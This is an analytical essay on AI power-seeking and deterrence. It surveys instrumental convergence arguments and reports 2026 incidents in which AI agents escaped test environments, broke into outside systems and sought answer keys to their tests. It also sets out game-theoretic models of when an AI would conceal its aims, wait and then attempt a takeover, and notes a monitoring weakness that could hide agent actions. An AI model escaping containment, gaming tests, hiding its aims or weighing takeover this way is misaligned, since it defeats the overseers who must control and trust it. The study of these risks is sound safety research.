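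It is also hard to know whether a model's written reasoning caused its choice. Payne reduced this problem by making the models write their assessments and forecasts before they chose an action. A better test would be to replay the same turn many times and leave the opponent's reaction out of half the replays. If the model chose the same action either way, the reaction did not affect its choice, even if its written reasoning mentioned it. This test is easy to run in a simulation but impossible for a historical event such as the Cuban missile crisis.

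Payne's results come from 21 games, so they are better evidence of what these models can do than of how often they do it. The opponents were also language models, trained on much of the same writing about nuclear strategy and without families or voters. A human opponent might give in to a threat that would not change a model's behavior, or remember it as an insult for decades.

### A community of agents that want power

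In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a whole community of agents values power. They simulated a settlement of 25 agents, all run by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each day, agents could work in one of three factories, explore, send messages, give resources away or attack each other. Agents that ran out of resources died.

Prompts instructed the agents to give more or less weight to particular human values. When all of them gave more weight to power, the population stayed smaller. A score for cooperation minus betrayal fell from 0.9 to 0.7, and the share of agents in the largest group connected through messages fell from 95 to 80 percent. Both scores are averages of only three runs. Across the experiments, emphasising power was strongly correlated with both betrayal and deception (0.87 for each).

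Output per agent rose, perhaps because fewer agents were sharing the factories. By one estimate, removing the desire for power brought the community closer to the point where its population would collapse. The emphasis on power also correlated positively with cooperation (0.67), which may mean that agents formed partnerships to gain power.

In one exchange, an agent demanded resources from another and threatened it. The other refused, and the first soon attacked. The attacker had noticed the resistance and responded by applying more pressure. Zhang and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such escalation was.

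The community's cooperation, equality, communication and output differed little when up to a quarter of the agents had the altered, power-seeking values, and much more when at least 70 percent did. A few power-seekers may do little harm to a community whose other members cooperate.

This is evidence that seeking power left the community worse off, but it doesn't show that it backfired on the agents that sought it. Zhang and colleagues report results for the whole community, and a smaller population could mean that power-seekers prospered at their neighbours' expense or that their neighbours united against them. Testing this would require placing a few power-seekers among ordinary agents and comparing how long each kind survived.

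## Would resistance deter an AI that seeks power?

The settlers in that simulation sought power because they were prompted to value it. Many researchers expect capable AI agents to seek power without such a prompt, meaning that they would acquire resources, influence or freedom from interference because these help with almost any goal. People would probably resist, and an AI that could foresee this might decide not to seek power.

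### Why almost any goal might favour power

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems built for very different purposes would share some drives, such as the drives to keep themselves running and to acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, and researchers now call it instrumental convergence. Staying on serves almost any goal an AI might have, because it can't fetch coffee or cure diseases once it has been switched off.

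Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the idea mathematically. He counts a position as more powerful if it lets an agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. He then considers an agent with random goals, which is equally likely to want any outcome. If one position offers everything another does and more, this agent is more likely to choose it. If the position adds options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to get there.

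Most real choices open some options and close others, so they can't be clearly ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In another, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it can rule out the bad outcome, which would have a one-in-six chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where that outcome has a one-in-two chance instead of one in three. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

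Opposition can force an AI to give up one kind of power to gain another. An AI that seized a company's computers would gain computing capacity but lose the help of the people who maintain them. Whether it had gained power overall might depend entirely on what it wanted to do. In such cases, we can't conclude from instrumental convergence that the AI would seize the computers, or from the prospect of opposition that it wouldn't.

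### What helps a goal and what an agent will do

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that by 2070 people would be able to build powerful AI agents and would have strong incentives to do so. In his view, agents with the right goals would be much harder to build than agents that merely looked attractive to use. Some of the faulty agents would seek power over people, and their power-seeking would grow until humanity had lost all its power, which would be a catastrophe. Resistance matters most to his claim that the power-seeking would grow, since people who noticed early attempts could try to stop later ones.

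Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments like Carlsmith's conflate three increasingly strong claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Such arguments need the third claim. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

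Some researchers have tried to close the gap with theorems. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that when the rewards in a simple model are shuffled among its states, keeping options open is the better choice at least as often as closing them. Shutdown closes every option, so avoiding it is better under most shuffles. Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can never leave. By the same theorem, going to Dreamland is then better under most shuffles. If it seems absurd to expect real agents to go there, then counting shuffles is a poor guide to their behaviour. He adds that training doesn't determine an agent's goals by shuffling them.

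Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a powerful AI would do because, as Thorstad notes elsewhere, a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to announce it.

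His main distinction is sound, but it weakens the hope that resistance will deter an AI. An agent might not show restraint even when restraint would serve its goals, just as some language models in simulated nuclear crises described a dangerous spiral and then escalated.

### An argument that an AI would hold back

The case for deterrence has four steps:

1. Seeking power provokes opposition.
2. The opposition costs the agent more than the power is worth to it.
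3. A capable agent would foresee this.
4. The agent would therefore refrain.

Whether seeking power provokes opposition depends partly on whether one agent's power reduces another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each defer to any topping another proposed. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody loses by it. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. An AI in that position would have to reduce people's power to increase its own, which would give them a reason to resist. An AI that only learned more chemistry might not provoke any resistance.

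### How people responded in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on the first step. In July, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test*, the agents had begun trying to escape their test environment in May, and nobody noticed for a time.

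OpenAI has also reported cases in which its models reached the public internet during tests run by other organisations. In one case, the British government's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched internet access on. The tests used weaker safeguards than ordinary products have, so they are weak evidence of how often models would do this in normal use.

OpenAI responded by planning tighter network controls and closer monitoring of its agents' written reasoning, and it paused some training. Anthropic also temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after its own agents acted without authorisation online (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained unauthorised internet access. It announced this hours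 after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Organisations that had suffered no attack responded too. *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (Reuters, 23 November 2026) reports that several large and mid-sized American banks limited how long their agents can work and which systems they can use, and kept passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach. The banks are also reviewing ways to disconnect an agent quickly, and testing backup processes for work such as fraud detection in case they need to disconnect one. The article relies on unnamed sources, who attribute the changes directly to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents.

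AI systems that overreached did bring restrictions on AI systems, but that doesn't show the agents were seeking power. OpenAI says they were looking for an answer key to the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three investigators, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. On either account, the agents wanted access because it would help with a test. That fits instrumental convergence on a small scale, but also ordinary cheating, and neither account describes agents accumulating power to use later.

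The incidents also don't show that any agent learned from the response. Most of the harm fell on others, since OpenAI lost training time and the banks restricted agents that had done nothing wrong. An agent that cares only about its present test has no reason to care if other systems are restricted later. The threat of restrictions could deter it only if it also cared about its own future work or its successors' work.

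The pauses were also short. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this on 23 October and said it had tightened security and barred internet access. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

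By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed initial training of its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). This shouldn't count as a response to overreach, because chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company also plans to wait 14 days after training an especially advanced model before using it to help improve future ones.

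Opposing AI is a burden on whoever does it. OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it asked for industry standards to protect companies that take longer over safety. President Donald Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". States face a similar difficulty when each hopes that another will take on the burden of opposing a rising power. An AI that understood this might reasonably expect people to resist only briefly.

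### When the prize is nearly everything

An agent may gain from seeking power even when it reliably meets resistance. In most of the cases in earlier sections, resistance reduced what a controller gained without leaving it worse off. An agent that expects to keep half of the power it takes may still decide to take it.

The calculation changes again if the agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent of the kind he considers would rank this at least as high as any other position. He accepts that absolute power is probably unattainable, but near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. Pursuing control can backfire only if others can still respond, and an agent with near-absolute power could prevent nearly all later opposition.

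The table gives the chance of success an agent would need before trying to increase its power. The agent's best possible outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, and a failed attempt leads to the worst outcome.

| Value of the agent's present position | Chance of success needed to try for a gain of 0.05 | Chance needed to try for absolute power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 60% |
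| 0.9 | 95% | 90% |

An agent in the middle row would refuse an 80 percent chance of a modest gain but accept the same chance of absolute power. Resistance that deters every small grab for power could therefore fail to deter an attempt to take everything. The last row is more encouraging, because an agent that can already get most of what it wants has little to gain from power, and even a 15 percent chance of failure would deter it.

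Tarsney draws a similar contrast between two possible futures. If some AI agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, instrumental convergence is a useful guide to what they will do. If they live in a world of many powers, as people do now, seeking power usually carries great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life, so the usefulness of power predicts much less about their behavior. Deterrence is likely to work best in the second case, where it is also less urgent.

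### Foreseeing resistance leaves four options

Resistance deters an AI only if the AI expects it, so defences the AI doesn't know about may defeat it without deterring it. A capable agent might predict how a company would respond to a small theft, because companies have faced many thefts. But no one has ever had to respond to an AI that tried to take control of a country, so the agent would have to guess how people would react. If it underestimated their resistance, it would fail, but it could do enormous harm first.

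Even if the AI foresees the resistance accurately, the argument for deterrence doesn't show that it would refrain from seeking power, because the AI could respond in other ways.

An AI might hold back because it has worked out that seeking power wouldn't serve its goals, or because it objects to taking power from people, as Thorstad objects to robbing banks. If the resistance later weakened, the first AI would have a reason to try, but the second would not. Tarsney leaves room for agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power, though he sees no reason to think agents are more likely to dislike it than to like it if we know nothing about their goals.

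A second option is for the AI to commit credibly to limits that would stop it from using power against people, which would give them less reason to resist. It would face the same commitment problem as a rising state. It might be better able than a government to show that it will keep its commitments, because its developers can test it thousands of times and examine its workings. But they can't yet interpret those workings reliably, so an AI with harmless goals might have no way to prove that they are harmless.

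The AI could also conceal its aims until it was strong enough to succeed. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. While the AI is weak, it cooperates because people would stop it if they knew what it wanted, but it no longer needs their approval once it is strong. People can learn little from its good behaviour before then, because a harmless AI would behave the same way. The threat of resistance does keep the AI from doing anything wrong during this period, so people may conclude that they have solved the problem.

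The last option is overwhelming force, in which the AI acts so quickly or on such a scale that people can't respond effectively. An AI that expected to win this way could ignore the resistance even if it foresaw every detail of it.

### When waiting is worth more than cooperating

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple model of the choice between cooperating and taking over. An AI earns one unit in every period that it runs. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p in each period. It values a unit one period later at γ times a unit now, where γ is a number below 1. Cooperating for as long as people allow is therefore worth

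1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it takes over, it pays a cost C, earns nothing in that period, and then runs forever. That is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance (p) that people shut the AI down in each period, cooperation is worth about 50 units to the AI, and a takeover is worth 99 before subtracting any losses from carrying it out. The AI would therefore take over if it expected those losses to be less than about 49 units. A short-sighted AI with γ at 0.5 wouldn't take over even if it would lose nothing in the process and people had a 50 percent chance of shutting it down in each period.

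Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI without strong alignment or outside controls will default to confrontation. But he assumes that every takeover succeeds and that an AI gains nothing by waiting. Under those assumptions, the AI can only cooperate or use overwhelming force immediately.

The model's results are different if success is uncertain. Suppose γ is still 0.99, and the AI loses 5 units by making an attempt and all further income if the attempt fails. Its chance of success rises from 20 percent in the first 50 periods to 95 percent after that because it grows more capable.

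| Chance of shutdown per period while cooperating | Value of attempting now | Value of waiting 50 periods, then attempting | Value of always cooperating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.8 | 89.9 | 91.0 | Cooperate |
| 1% | 14.8 | 64.5 | 50.3 | Wait, then attempt |
| 10% | 14.8 | 9.4 | 9.2 | Attempt now |

The AI has the same goal and foresees the same risks in every row. Only its treatment while it behaves well differs, and that is enough to move it from restraint to concealment and then to an attempt to take power that will probably fail. Shutting down a cooperative AI has the same weakness as punishing villagers who stayed out of a rebellion, because good behaviour no longer offers much protection.

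People can also deter the AI by making takeover harder. With a 1 percent chance of shutdown, cooperation is the AI's best option as long as a takeover attempt never has more than about a 56 percent chance of success. That limit is 97 percent if the chance of shutdown is 0.1 percent, and 14 percent if it is 10 percent. Threatening well-behaved systems therefore offsets some of the deterrence that defences against takeover provide.

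But people may have good reason to shut down an AI that has behaved well, because an AI waiting for a chance to seize power would behave well too. Some of OpenAI's safeguards were still in doubt after the summer's incidents. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review had found weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked. When concealment is harder to detect, people have more reason to act on suspicion, so even an AI with harmless intentions has more reason to fear being shut down.

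### Trust or strike first

Saklakov models this mutual fear as a game in which people either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| People trust it | High for both | Very low for people, value of a takeover for the AI |
| People strike first | Moderate for people, zero for the AI | Low for both |

He argues that peace can be stable if the AI would lose by taking over, but that if it would gain or break even, people will strike first, the AI will fight, and conflict is inevitable.

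The second conclusion depends on a payoff that he doesn't specify. If people strike first, the AI gets zero by accepting shutdown and a "low" payoff by fighting. If that low payoff is below zero, for example because fighting uses up resources before the AI loses anyway, the AI does better to accept shutdown. But if the AI will cooperate, people do better to trust it, and if they trust it, it does better to fight. Whatever the two sides choose, one of them has a reason to change, so the only stable pattern is for both to choose unpredictably.

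Some numbers show what that would look like. Let the four outcomes be worth the following:

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and cooperation | 10 | 50 |
| People trust, AI fights | −100 | 90 |
| People strike, AI accepts shutdown | 5 | 0 |
| People strike, AI fights | −10 | −10 |

In the stable pattern, people strike first 80 percent of the time and the AI fights only about 5 percent of the time. In about three cases out of four, people shut down an AI that wasn't going to fight. This pattern is bad for everyone, but war isn't inevitable, since both sides attack in only about 4 percent of cases.

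The hopeful half of his result also needs a qualification. An AI that would lose by attacking people who trust it might still do better by fighting than by accepting shutdown. In that case, peace and mutual attack are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. The same is true of two states that would both prefer to hold back from an AI race.

Saklakov also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, which removes the uncertainty that usually drives a security dilemma. He warns that people might attack a harmless AI out of suspicion. This is plausible, but his game can't show it because nobody in the game has mistaken suspicions. He argues that verifying an advanced AI's incentives may be too difficult for any computer in practice. If so, people probably won't have the knowledge that his peaceful outcome requires.

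### Giving an AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to disempower each other.

They propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict. Economic rights would let people and AI systems make many small trades, so each side would lose a continuing income if it attacked. Suppose a successful attack were worth 50 units to an AI and each year of trade were worth 4. The AI would gain more by attacking if it expected ten years of trade (40 units), but more by trading if it expected twenty (80 units).

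This depends on the AI continuing to need people. Trade can benefit both parties even if one is better at everything, but a sufficiently advanced AI might gain more from taking the land and energy that people use than from trading with them. People would also have to make the AI's rights hard to withdraw, or it would have little reason to rely on those rights. An AI concealing its aims would welcome the right to own property, because it could become stronger without provoking anyone.

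In the model with uncertain success, rights that made shutdown less likely could move an AI from the middle row of the table to the top one, where cooperating is slightly better for it, at 91.0 units against 89.9. But if an attempt did not lose the AI 5 units, waiting would be worth about 93 units and the AI would again do better to wait. Rights would improve the AI's life under human control, but they would also make waiting safer, so they are a poor substitute for defences that keep a takeover unlikely to succeed.
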